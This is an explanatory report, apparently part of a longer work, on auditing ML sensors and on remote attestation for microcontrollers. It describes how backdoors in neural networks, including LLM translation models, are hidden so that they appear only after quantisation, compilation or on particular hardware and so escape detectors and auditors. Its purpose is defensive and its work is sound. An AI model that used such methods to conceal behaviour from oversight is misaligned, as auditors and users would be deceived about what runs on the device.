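Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers and then round the weights so that each fits in eight bits. This is called quantisation. If s is the size of one step on the coarser scale, a weight w becomes

ŵ = s × round(w/s)

With s = 0.01, for example, the weights 0.256 and 0.264 both become 0.26. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same eight-bit model, even though they may behave differently before conversion.

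An attacker can exploit this to hide misbehaviour that appears only after rounding. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained translation models to misbehave, then calculated the range of values for each weight that would round to the same number. They then trained the models to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. The repaired models passed the tests at full precision, but rounding brought the misbehaviour back. When translating English military messages into Ukrainian, they never confused friend and enemy in the full-precision tests but did so in up to 85.02% of cases after rounding.

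The messages were synthetic, and the models had more than a billion weights, thousands of times as many as a person detector. But the method needs only rounding, which small models also undergo. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) cites earlier attacks of this kind, including one that makes a neural network misclassify chosen inputs. An auditor who examines only the full-precision model therefore examines a different model from the one on the chip.

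The available tools for detecting backdoors may not work on the eight-bit model itself. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried five detection methods on image classifiers with an ordinary backdoor that a visible patch in the picture triggers. The methods detected the backdoor in 20% of the tests at full precision and in none at eight bits, although the patch still worked more than 99% of the time at that precision. The 20% is apparently two successes out of ten, from five methods and two collections of pictures, so the tools were poor even at full precision.

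### Compilers that add or change behaviour

Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) did the same for neural networks. They altered TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, so that it added a few operations to the model it was compiling. The training data and the weights stay clean, because the backdoor doesn't exist until compilation.

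The trigger is a ten-by-ten-pixel patch in a low-contrast part of the picture. In each of the three colour channels, the attacker sets every pixel either to the patch's average value or to one step away from it, following a secret pattern. The eye cannot see the difference. The pattern has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits, so nobody will find it by trying pictures. The backdoor worked every time in the tests and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

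Clifford and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor in a compiled language model. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Three of the added functions had suspicious names, but an attacker could remove the names, and a missing name would not be suspicious by itself because the analysis software already failed to name 114 harmless functions. They concluded that an auditor would need prior knowledge of the attack to find the backdoor. A cryptographic signature would not help, because it identifies who released the model but does not show whether their compiler inserted a backdoor.

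The pixel pattern is a poor trigger for a sealed camera because, like a signature stored in single bits, it would not survive the camera's electrical noise. Clifford and colleagues accept that random noise could disable this version. A dishonest compiler could instead insert a coarser trigger, such as the card with 40 squares. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A small sensor maker may find this hard if it depends on the chip company's own conversion tools, and its auditor then has to trust one more company.

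Even an honest compiler can change a model's answers, because it merges and reorders operations to save time. Computers round after each step of floating-point arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of less than one millionth between models before and after compilation, and the answers were the same on 100 random test inputs for each model. But they also built models that magnify these differences halfway through the network to activate a backdoor. Before compilation, the backdoor's trigger did nothing, and four backdoor detectors found no fault. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time.

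Such discrepancies can also arise by accident. Chen and colleagues searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and in 31 they found patterns that changed the prediction after compilation. These accidental discrepancies occur where a model is almost undecided between two answers, and they are not evidence of the intentions of whoever trained it. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) examines whether attackers can plant similar discrepancies in language models.

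The processor can act as the trigger too. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two Nvidia graphics processors. The exact answer is 1, but one processor returned 0.99999994 and the other 0.99999905. They then adjusted image classifiers so that a chosen picture got one label on one processor and a different label on another. This succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of processors, except one pair that computed identical results for one of the models. The attack became unreliable with five or more chosen pictures, so it suits an attacker targeting a specific picture. An auditor who runs the maker's model on a different processor from the device's can therefore get a clean result that does not hold on the device.

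### Two microcontrollers, one model

Eight-bit models on microcontrollers ought to be less exposed to this problem, because the sum of whole numbers doesn't depend on the order of addition. Yadav tested whether the outputs of two cheap chips exactly matched those of the standard reference software.

One of the chips was the ESP32-S3, which the later Person Sensor also used. The main model crashed it at first because part of Espressif's software library wrote past the end of its memory. After Yadav repaired the fault, all 120 output values for 20 photographs matched the reference. However, 111 of these matches were weak evidence because the values were at the end of the eight-bit scale, where small errors disappear. Yadav therefore also compared the 120 values from one step earlier in the calculation. None of these were at the end of the scale, and all of them matched.

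The RP2040, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, did not match. With the smallest model, it produced exactly the right outputs for only 5 of the 20 photographs, and it chose a different class for two others. The error began in the layer that averages values across the picture, but Yadav did not identify why. An auditor who had tested this model on a desktop computer would have described the RP2040's behaviour wrongly, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

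Yadav found three more faults in Espressif's library, none of which affected the models in the study. Espressif had already removed the memory fault from a newer version, but the note accompanying the change did not mention the fault. An auditor who relied on such notes would not have learned that the older version was unsafe.

An auditor can measure how often a compiled model disagrees with the original. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds random variations of a picture to both models and keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. The method accepts the compiled model if the rate of disagreement is below a chosen limit, rejects it if the rate is clearly above, and otherwise gives no verdict. With a limit of one in a thousand, 840 checks produced 817 acceptances, 4 rejections and 19 cases without a verdict.

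These tests used compilers for larger computers. The guarantee covers only the kind of variation sampled, so, like the 3/n bound, it cannot rule out a secret trigger. An auditor could instead compare the compiled model with an approved copy, but *(A)iSpy* (2026) points out that no public registry of such copies exists. The compiled model depends on the original model, software versions, settings and hardware, so a registry would need an entry for each combination.

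### The chip in hand and the units in the shops

An auditor who trusts the compiler and has an approved program next reads the flash memory, the permanent storage that holds the firmware, and compares its contents with that program. On an unlocked microcontroller, the auditor connects a programming tool, copies the memory and computes its hash. Serial numbers and calibration values differ between units, so the auditor has to leave those areas out of the hash and make sure nothing else is hidden in them.

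A maker that follows good security practice will have locked the chip. If each chip encrypts its memory with its own key, identical firmware looks different on every unit, so the auditor can't check it by comparing memory contents. The maker can supply an unlocked unit, but then the auditor is examining a unit that the maker prepared for the audit. The auditor also can't rely on the firmware to supply a copy of itself, because firmware designed to deceive could return the approved program instead. Remote attestation tries to solve this problem by using hardware to provide evidence of which firmware is on the device.

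One matching unit is also weak evidence about the others. Suppose the maker altered 1% of the units in a very large production run. The formula behind the 3/n bound applies here, with units in place of trials. For a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit in a random sample of n, the auditor needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so 299 units. At ten dollars each, they cost $2,990. To catch an alteration in one unit in a thousand, the auditor needs 2,995 units, or almost $30,000 worth. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every altered unit and that the maker has no influence over the choice. Buying anonymously from many shops helps with the choice, though the shops may hold several versions of the board, as happened with the Person Sensor.

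Sampling works against a maker that alters units at random but not against one that alters a single unit and sends it to a particular person. If the maker alters one unit in a million, a sample of 299 has about a 0.03% chance of including it, and no chance if that unit goes straight to its target.

### Trail of Bits and the Orb

The Orb is an iris scanner made for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project. It photographs a person's eyes and converts the photos into an iris code, which Worldcoin uses to check that nobody registers twice. The Orb is a much larger computer than a person detector, with 6.7 gigabytes of memory and its own version of Linux, but its makers promise something similar about raw images.

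Tools for Humanity, which develops the Orb, hired the security firm Trail of Bits on behalf of the Worldcoin Foundation to check that promise. Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap (2024), in *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*, describe six engineer-weeks spent reviewing version 3.0.10 of the software in August 2023. They had the source code and direct access to two Orbs, one set up for development and one for production. They tested four claims, all about data.

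| Claim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| By default, the Orb stores no personal data and sends none except the iris code | No violation found in this version |
| If users agree to share images, the Orb encrypts them and cannot decrypt them | Key for decryption absent from the production software |
| The Orb receives nothing from a user's phone except a QR code | No violation found, but no search for malware |
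| The Orb never stores the iris code and sends it only once | Supported by the code review |

The auditors reported 12 problems. The most serious concerned ZBar, the library that reads the QR codes. When the auditors fed it malformed input, a technique called fuzzing, some barcodes made it read memory it should not. The Orb accepted many kinds of barcode when it needed only one, so an attacker might have been able to take control of the device by showing it a malicious barcode. The auditors did not try to build such an attack. Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin*, the firm's own summary, lists seven of the problems as resolved, three as partially resolved and two as unresolved.

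The Orb's code contained an optional feature that writes iris codes to a log, so whether the Orb kept them depended on one compile-time setting. Czarnota and colleagues found the feature switched off in the instructions for production builds. This is good evidence that the Orbs in use don't log iris codes, provided they were built from those instructions. The team's agreement with Tools for Humanity excluded any check that Orbs in the field matched the claims. The production Orb they examined was also unusual because the company had unlocked it to give them access.

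The agreement also excluded the hardware, the software that starts the Orb, the secure chip that signs the iris codes, the company's servers, and attacks by malicious employees. The auditors wrote that they had "assumed good intentions" when they checked the claim about phones. They ran out of time for comprehensive tests of the neural-network libraries. The audit is useful evidence that the company had not leaked images through careless programming in version 3.0.10. It offers little assurance if the company wanted to deceive its auditors, and it provides no evidence about how well the models work.

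The press was less cautious. ID Tech Wire's headline, *Worldcoin’s Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports*, covers all of Worldcoin's data handling, though the article warns that the audited version may have been out of date. Biometric Update's headline, *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection*, is similarly broad. According to Coinlive, the company froze version 3.0.10 on 8 July 2023, and Orbs were running version 4.0.34 by 14 March 2024, around the time the report came out.

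Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code* reports that the project published the Orb's main program with some redactions, so outsiders can read most of it without a contract. The redactions prevent them from compiling a complete copy to compare with a real Orb. Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check* (2024) is a separate audit of the system that compares iris codes after they leave the Orb.

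Regulators looked at whether Worldcoin should collect the data. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there, after complaints that it informed people poorly, scanned minors and gave people no way to withdraw consent. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive, and also ordered the company to stop. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which handles the case for the European Union, ordered Worldcoin to introduce a proper procedure for deleting data, and Worldcoin appealed. These orders don't contradict the audit, because the law may forbid the company to keep the iris code even if that is all an Orb sends, as promised.

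### Google's partly public gateway

Google lets outsiders read some of the relevant code without hiring them. Its Private Compute Core, introduced with Android 12 in 2021, is an isolated part of the phone's software for features that process sensitive data, such as Live Caption, which subtitles speech. These features can't access the network directly and have to go through a separate app called Private Compute Services, whose source code Google has published.

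The arrangement resembles a sealed sensing unit whose output pin is publicly documented. A reviewer can check which kinds of request the gateway passes on, and recheck them after each published change. But the proprietary features behind the gateway determine the contents of a permitted request. The reviewer also has to trust that the phone runs the published code and that Android blocks every other route to the network.

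Google has also paid NCC Group for advice on how closed such systems should be. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) warns that closed designs can leave customers too dependent on the vendor's security and create "challenges around transparency and third party assurance". It draws on existing research and threat modelling, not on an audit of Google's phones.

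### Datasheets

A sensor maker can also publish a document and let buyers judge for themselves. Stewart and colleagues proposed a datasheet format for ML sensors that combines an ordinary hardware specification with information about the training data, the model, privacy, environmental impact and test results. One part is a label that lists each sensor in the device and whether its data are stored or transmitted. According to the label for their open-source person detector, the camera records continuously but the device neither stores nor transmits the data, and it has no security mechanisms because its hardware is too limited.

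A datasheet makes a vague promise specific enough to test. If it states that the camera's data never leave the unit, a reader knows what would count as a violation. But the datasheet is not evidence that the statement is true, and Stewart and colleagues concede that the format depends on the "accuracy and honesty" of manufacturers. They also had to obscure details of the commercial sensor's training data, model and training procedure to protect its maker's intellectual property, and an auditor would need those details to retrain the model.

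They suggest that blockchain technology could help with audits. A blockchain could show that nobody had changed a datasheet since its publication, but it couldn't show that the datasheet was accurate. They also suggest certification by a trusted third party, which would help more. When they wrote, no certification body or standard existed specifically for ML sensors. They proposed that the TinyML Foundation, an industry association, or the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could fill the gap.

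### What certificates now require

Governments and industry have since introduced or extended several schemes for the security of connected products. None of the four main ones is specific to ML sensors, and they differ in how much they rely on the maker.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most hardware and software with a data connection | The maker, for most products |
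| EN 18031 | Internet-connected radio equipment sold in the EU | The maker, if it applies the standards in full and no listed exception applies |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Wireless consumer devices, voluntarily | An accredited laboratory |
| PSA Certified | Chips, their software and devices, voluntarily | A laboratory, which at the lowest level only reviews the maker's questionnaire |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027. From then on, a product must protect the data it handles, process only the data it needs and reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Its manufacturer must also keep a list of its software components. Security cameras and smart-home assistants belong to a stricter category, but their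 makers can still assess their own products if they follow approved standards.

The Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, normally through security updates, for a support period that is usually at least five years. This conflicts with the aim of Warden and colleagues, who wanted ML sensors to accept no updates so that an audit would stay valid. A maker may leave out a requirement that does not apply to its product if it explains why in the technical documentation, but it is unclear whether authorities would accept that explanation for a sealed camera.

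Manufacturers can use the three EN 18031 standards to meet European security rules for radio equipment, in force since August 2025. One standard concerns personal data and covers, for example, how a device controls access and protects what it stores. The rules don't apply to a sensing unit without a radio, the design Warden and colleagues preferred for privacy, so such a unit would not get this certificate on its own. A Wi-Fi lamp containing the unit would have to comply.

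The US Cyber Trust Mark requires outside testing, which in principle makes it stronger. The Federal Communications Commission approved the programme in March 2024, but the programme's first lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025. PSA Certified focuses on the chip. At its higher levels, laboratories attack the chip's root of trust, the hardware and minimal code on which its other security functions depend. This testing could give a verifier more confidence in a locked chip or a signed report about its firmware.

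None of the four schemes measures how often a person detector misses people, compares its errors across skin tones or searches its weights for a backdoor. They protect the model from tampering as they would any other software, so a certified unit could be protecting a model that fails to detect anyone holding a particular card. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk, which are unlikely to include a detector that switches on a bedroom lamp.

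## Remote attestation and proof of execution on microcontrollers

An auditor can't copy the memory of a locked chip or trust its firmware to supply an accurate copy. In remote attestation, a small part of the chip that the ordinary firmware cannot alter reports what the memory holds.

### A signed report on the memory

De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, describe the usual exchange in four steps:

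1. The verifier sends the device a challenge, usually a fresh random number.
2. The chip's root of trust reads the firmware and computes a short code from the firmware, the challenge and a secret key.
3. The device returns the code.
4. The verifier decides whether the code corresponds to an acceptable state of the memory.

Their work builds on an earlier attestation design called VRASED, which computes the code as

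H = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory)

K is a secret key inside the device. KDF turns K and the challenge into a one-time key, and HMAC combines that key with the contents of the measured memory to produce H. Nobody can feasibly produce the right H without K, and changing one bit of the firmware gives a different H. The verifier has a copy of K, makes the same calculation with the approved program and compares the results. Because the challenge is new each time, a device cannot pass by replaying an answer from before somebody tampered with it.

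Other designs use a digital signature, so the verifier needs only a public key. The root of trust signs the challenge together with a hash of the firmware, and the verifier compares that hash with the reference measurement, the known hash of the approved software. Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, in *RFC 9783*, specify a format for these signed reports on chips that follow a security architecture from the processor designer Arm. In an older version of the format, set out in Arm's *Initial Attestation report*, the entry for each piece of software has fields for its hash, its version and its signer's identity, but none of these fields describes what the software does with a picture.

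Malware could try to escape detection by copying itself into a part of memory that the root of trust has already read. VRASED's hardware prevents this by keeping the measured memory unchanged until the calculation ends, and it resets the chip if any software breaks the rules. Waiting for the calculation to end can delay urgent work on the device. *SMARM+* (2026) instead measures memory in a shuffled order and protects that order from ordinary software, so malware cannot tell which part comes next.

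A sensing unit inside a lamp has no network connection, so the lamp's main chip has to relay messages between the unit and the verifier. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, calls such a product a "composite device". The lamp's chip could withhold the sensing unit's report but could not forge one without the unit's key, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the integrator. The person detector in the 2022 proposal has no way to receive the verifier's challenge, so its maker would have to add one.

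### Why a matching hash does not prove what ran

A person detector can hold exactly the approved program and answer the challenge correctly without ever having run that program. Code in unmeasured memory could be controlling the pin. Malware could also replace the program after one challenge and restore it before the next. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add that ordinary attestation doesn't connect a particular output to the program, so even if the program did run, something else could have changed its output.

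An attacker can also misuse a program without changing it. Many programs for microcontrollers use languages such as C, in which an oversized input can overwrite the address where the program should continue. The processor then runs the program's own instructions in an order the attacker chose. The stored program is unchanged, so its hash still matches. *Tiny-CFA* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2020) describes this problem and addresses it by adding instructions that log every jump the program makes and including the log in the report. The verifier then checks the log against the paths the program is supposed to take.

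This helps when an intruder has taken over an honest maker's program, but not when the sensor's maker wrote the program to send pictures out, because the instructions that send them are then on one of the intended paths.

### TrustZone-M and the size of the secure world

A root of trust must keep its key where other software cannot read it. On many newer Arm microcontrollers, TrustZone-M makes this possible by dividing the chip into a secure world and a non-secure world. Code in the non-secure world cannot read or change secure memory, and it can call secure functions only through fixed entry points. The secure world normally holds a small amount of code for starting the chip safely, storing keys and making attestation reports. The operating system and the application run in the non-secure world, and *SMARM+* treats all software there as hostile.

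Two circuits determine which world a memory address belongs to, as Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) explain in *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*. One, designed by Arm, lets software define up to eight regions. The other, designed by the chip manufacturer, applies a fixed rule, which on most of these chips depends on a single bit of the address. If their results differ, the more protective one applies. The ESP32-S3 in the later Person Sensor cannot use TrustZone-M because it does not have an Arm processor.

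A whole model, such as the person detector, rarely fits in the secure world. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a development board with 64 kilobytes of secure working memory and 192 kilobytes of non-secure memory. Its image classifier, a small version of the ResNet network, took up just over 76 kilobytes after its weights were rounded.

Besides taking up memory, running a model in the secure world requires a software library much longer than the rest of the code there. A bug in the library could expose the attestation key, which is stored in the same protected area. Some designers put only a few sensitive layers of the model in the secure world and run the rest outside. This saves memory, but the secure world still needs the library to run those layers.

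### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is a signed report that a given piece of code ran to completion and produced a given output. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built APEX, originally called VAPE, which they believe was the first system to provide such proofs on very small devices.

APEX adds a circuit to the microcontroller that controls a single bit called EXEC, which no software can write. As Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2022), in *ASAP*, summarise the rules, EXEC is 1 only if

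- the program ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption;
- nothing changed the program or its output before the attestation that followed;
- nothing except the program wrote to the working memory while it ran.

The root of trust then measures the program, its output and the EXEC bit together. If EXEC is 1, the verifier can conclude that this program produced this output after the challenge arrived. APEX runs the program before attestation. An earlier design, SMART, attested the program before starting it, so the attestation could not show whether the program finished.

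De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues checked the circuit's design with automated verification software. They tested it on a version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller with a few kilobytes of working memory. The circuit added about 12% more logic and 2% more registers. By comparison, the cheapest separate security chip cost about ten times as much as the microcontroller. But APEX requires changes to the circuitry around the processor, so nobody can install it on a detector already on sale.

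The designers' claim that the resulting sensors "cannot lie" is true only of the steps inside the device. If somebody holds a photograph of a person in front of the lens, a detector with APEX will produce a valid proof that it detected a person.

APEX's ban on interruptions can also keep a device from responding to its user. Caulfield and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump that injects a drug for a set time. Under APEX, the pump's processor has to count down without a break, so if the patient presses the cancel button, the injection continues until the count ends. Their design, ASAP, allows selected interruptions if the code that handles them is part of the measured program.

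### VECODI and its third environment

VECODI, published in June 2026, applies proof of execution to neural networks on chips already on sale. Kiri and colleagues divide the work among four parties. The model provider trains the model and installs it along with the program that runs it. The edge device takes the readings. The model consumer gets permission from the provider to request a set number of results, and the verifier checks them. In a person detector, the sensor maker would be the provider and the lamp company could be the consumer. The same organisation may be both consumer and verifier.

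The program, which the paper calls F, contains the camera driver and the inference library. Since F doesn't fit comfortably in the secure world and isn't safe in the non-secure one, Kiri and colleagues created a third environment between them, named Shangri-La. It occupies ordinary non-secure memory, and the secure world changes that memory's status as needed:

1. At installation, the provider stores F and the model on the device, with the model's most sensitive layers encrypted. The secure world keeps a hash of the package and the key to decrypt those layers.
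2. To prepare a session, the secure world checks the package against the hash, decrypts the private layers and marks the whole area as secure, so that non-secure software cannot touch it.
3. When a signed request arrives, the secure world checks the signature and the remaining allowance. It then turns off interrupts, marks the area as non-secure and starts F.
4. F takes a picture, runs the model and returns the result. The secure world erases F's temporary memory and marks the area as secure again.

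The area is exposed while F runs, but no other software can run at the same time because the chip has only one processor core and interrupts are off. F never runs with the secure world's privileges, so if it contains a bug, an attacker may be able to falsify its results but cannot reach the attestation key.

After F finishes, the secure world signs the proof:

T = Sign(device key; F, u, model identifier, settings, result, provider's public key)

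The counter u increases with each request, so an old proof cannot pass for a new one. The settings are public inputs, such as the camera configuration. If a verifier changes any of these items, the signature no longer matches.

The verifier does not receive the picture, so it cannot check the result by running the model again. Zero-knowledge proofs can verify the result without the picture, but they require a lot of computation. VECODI instead relies on the identity of the program, F, which includes the instructions that read the camera. The proof establishes that F ran from start to finish without interference. A verifier that knows what F does can therefore conclude that the result came from a fresh camera picture and the named model.

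### What the 95.64% and the 0.83 milliseconds measure

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board from STMicroelectronics with a 110-megahertz Arm processor. They compared it with a design that keeps F, including the inference library, in the secure world. VECODI needs 1,523 lines of secure code, 95.64% fewer than the 34,865 lines that design needs.

This is a large reduction in the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, but its size differs for the provider and the verifier. The provider can exclude F because a fault in F doesn't endanger the keys. A verifier who wants to rely on the result must still trust F. The 1,523 lines also cover only VECODI's own four functions, not Trusted Firmware-M, the open-source package that runs in the secure world and supplies the cryptography.

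The slowdown was 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, on a run of about 1.16 seconds. The full model did not fit in the secure memory, so the team's baseline was a version of the comparison design that ran in non-secure memory. The slowdown excludes the 230 milliseconds it took to sign the proof, because the comparison design would also have to sign its results. For a buyer comparing VECODI with a detector that signs nothing, the total including signing is about 1.39 seconds, roughly 20% longer than the unsigned run.

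At 230 milliseconds per signature, this chip could sign at most four results a second, even if the model took no time. Kiri and colleagues suggest that F could take several pictures in one run and sign the results together. The device would then ignore interrupts for even longer.

The main measurements used a picture already stored on the board. In a separate trial with pictures from a camera, ten runs averaged 1.43 seconds, again less than a millisecond slower than the unprotected version. The team also tried to read the private layers, overwrite F, replay an old request, exceed the allowance and use a forged identifier. The board blocked every attempt. The team tested each kind of attack only once, so the results are evidence that the prototype works as designed, but little evidence that it would resist attacks the team did not think of.

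### A valid proof from a program that leaks

VECODI assumes that the model provider is honest. Kiri and colleagues argue that the provider has no reason to steal a model it already has, and would gain nothing by forging results because it already chooses the model. This assumption makes sense for a company that wants to protect its model from customers and hackers. But a verifier who distrusts the sensor maker needs protection from the party that VECODI assumes is honest. Without forging anything, the maker could install a model that doesn't detect anyone holding a particular card, and the proof of "no person" would still be valid.

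The provider also has to ensure that F is correct and leaks no sensitive information, by which the paper means the model. Suppose a sensor maker writes F as follows:

1. Take a picture.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Send the picture to the maker's server through the device's radio.
4. Return "person" or "no person".

The maker installs this program and publishes its hash as the reference measurement. When a verifier asks for a result, the device runs F without interruption and signs a proof. The hash matches, the counter is correct and the result came from the camera, so the verifier accepts the proof even though the picture has been sent to the maker's server.

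Finding the third step requires reading F. The verifier needs to know F to check the proof, so an outsider could examine the compiled program, though not the model's encrypted layers. Even if F contained no such step, the data claim would remain unproven, because VECODI does not reserve the camera for F. F reads the camera from the non-secure state, and other software running there could take pictures between requests that the proof would not cover.

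*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020), an older design for phones, comes closer to what a verifier needs. It isolates a speech recogniser from the rest of the phone and uses TrustZone to give it protected access to the microphone. Both the user and the company that owns the model receive an attestation report. The company sends its encrypted model only after checking the report, so the program that runs the model contains no secrets and can be open source. Outsiders could therefore read the code that determines where the sound goes, while the model stays private. That would help with a data claim but would not settle a behaviour claim about the hidden model. The prototype also needed a phone-class processor with several cores.

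### Who issues the key and who explains the hash

An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it and the reference measurement the verifier compares it with. In the IETF's attestation architecture, an endorser vouches that a key belongs to a device that reports accurately, and a reference value provider supplies the approved hashes. The architecture describes each as "typically a manufacturer". If the sensor maker fills both roles, the verifier relies on it to identify both the trustworthy devices and the acceptable measurements.

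The maker's control over the key is the more serious problem. A factory can generate keys on its own computers and copy them into the chips. If the factory keeps a copy of a key, an ordinary laptop can use it to sign a report that the device holds the approved firmware, whatever the device holds. The IETF requires factories to protect the keys. It notes that encrypting them takes further keys, which also need protection, and that some factories rely on locked doors and limited access, but none of these measures helps if the factory's owner is the suspect.

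The chip could generate its own key pair and never release the private key, but someone would still have to record which public keys came from genuine chips, and a dishonest maker could add its own key to the list. Recent designs still depend on trusting whoever sets up the keys. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) has each meter receive its secret key during a "trusted manufacturing or commissioning process". In Offline Model Guard, the key comes from a certificate issued by the phone's vendor.

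The kind of key also determines who can check a report. With a shared secret such as VRASED's K, anyone who can verify a report can also forge one, so the maker can't hand K to every customer. Kiri and colleagues consider shared keys as a way to make VECODI faster and suggest that the provider could then be the only verifier. Outsiders would have to ask the provider whether a proof from its own device was valid.

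The sensor maker may write the code that produces the reports. Kiri and colleagues extended the secure-world software on an ordinary development board, and a sensor maker could do the same to make its device always report the approved hash. Measuring the secure world too would guard against this. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), a draft update to the IETF architecture, describes layered reports in which a key built into the hardware signs the state of the firmware, and a key held by the firmware signs the state of the operating system. The verifier would then detect altered reporting code, provided the chip company is honest and controls the bottom layer.

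The hash is weak in a different way, because it is usually only 32 bytes long and nothing about the program can be read from it. The only way to find out which program it represents is to obtain that program and compute the hash again. Anyone can do this if the maker publishes its source code and the build is reproducible, but if the maker keeps the program secret, a customer can conclude from a matching hash only that the device holds whatever the maker has approved.

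### Attestation by stopwatch

Timing-based attestation needs neither keys nor protected hardware, both of which bring in other companies. The verifier sends a challenge, and the device's software computes a checksum over its own memory. The designers make this calculation as fast as the chip allows. To produce the correct checksum, altered firmware would have to redirect each memory read to a clean copy of the approved program, which takes extra instructions, so a late answer suggests tampering.

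Suppose the calculation takes one second on an uncompromised device and the redirection adds 1%. The verifier then has to detect a 10-millisecond delay, which a home Wi-Fi network can easily cause. Caulfield and colleagues call the assumptions of precise timing and constant communication delays unrealistic for networked devices. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues agree, though they accept that old devices without security hardware have no alternative.

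A verifier with the device on a workbench could remove most of the variation by using a short cable, but the method would still depend on knowing how fast the chip can run. A dishonest maker could declare a lower clock speed than the chip supports and use the difference to hide the extra work. A device with a concealed radio could send the challenge to a faster computer. Hardware that deviates from its specification can therefore defeat the test, even though the test was meant to detect such deviations.

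### Physical attacks on the root of trust

VECODI and Offline Model Guard exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. This is standard for TrustZone designs, but a detector in a rented flat or a shop spends years within reach of people who might want to tamper with it. Anyone who extracts its attestation key can sign false reports that appear to come from the device.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such chips by inducing faults, which means briefly disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake. *TrustZone-M(eh)*, a talk to the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, showed how to bypass security features on one TrustZone-M chip with about five dollars' worth of equipment. Saß and colleagues later attacked four TrustZone-M chips, two of which had specific defences against induced faults. They could read secure memory from non-secure firmware, and the attack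 took about a day on average. They had physical access and some knowledge of the firmware, and they reported the findings to NXP, which makes the two better-defended chips.

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a microcontroller that uses TrustZone-M and has detectors for some kinds of induced fault. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so it extended the deadline and doubled the prize. By January 2025 it had four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, and a security firm it hired had found a fifth attack. All four winners needed physical access to the chip, and some used costly laboratory equipment. The company conceded that it had overestimated both the effectiveness of its detectors and the cost of a laser attack.

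*Security through Transparency*, a research paper by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, describes the attacks. Slides for the paper from USENIX, a computing association, list four of the five attacks as fixed in later revisions of the chip, so a verifier who relies on an RP2350 needs to know which revision is in the device. One encouraging result of the contest is that none of the winning attacks worked through software alone.

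Other chips have had flaws that software could exploit. In an attack called BUSted, a program in the non-secure world detected small delays when different parts of the chip tried to use the same internal connection. Assuming that nobody has physical access to the chip would not have ruled out this attack. Two papers cite BUSted as a breach of TrustZone-M: *SoK* (2024), which surveys the security of Arm's small processors, and *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023), which proposes a way to find such leaks before a chip goes into production.

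These attacks matter less to a verifier who suspects the sensor maker than to one who trusts the maker but not the landlord who owns the detector, because a maker that controls the keys doesn't have to extract them.

The designs leave the verifier with different things to take on trust:

| Design | What a valid answer establishes | What the verifier still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing-based attestation | The memory held the expected program | Exact timing, steady delays and the stated speed of the chip |
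| VRASED | The memory held the expected program when the device answered | The added hardware, the shared key and the reference measurement |
| APEX | The expected program ran and produced this output | Everything VRASED requires, and the program itself |
| VECODI | The expected program ran with the expected model and produced this result | The chip, the secure-world code, the device key, the program and the model provider |
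| Offline Model Guard | The phone loaded the expected program in isolation | The phone's vendor, its processor, its secure world and the program |

### From one audited unit to every unit

Defenders of attestation can accept that it doesn't establish what a program does, because an audit is supposed to do that. The auditor examines one program thoroughly and publishes its hash, and each customer can then challenge their own unit at home to check that it runs the same program. Without attestation, the auditor would have to buy and examine hundreds of units and would probably still miss one prepared for a particular customer.

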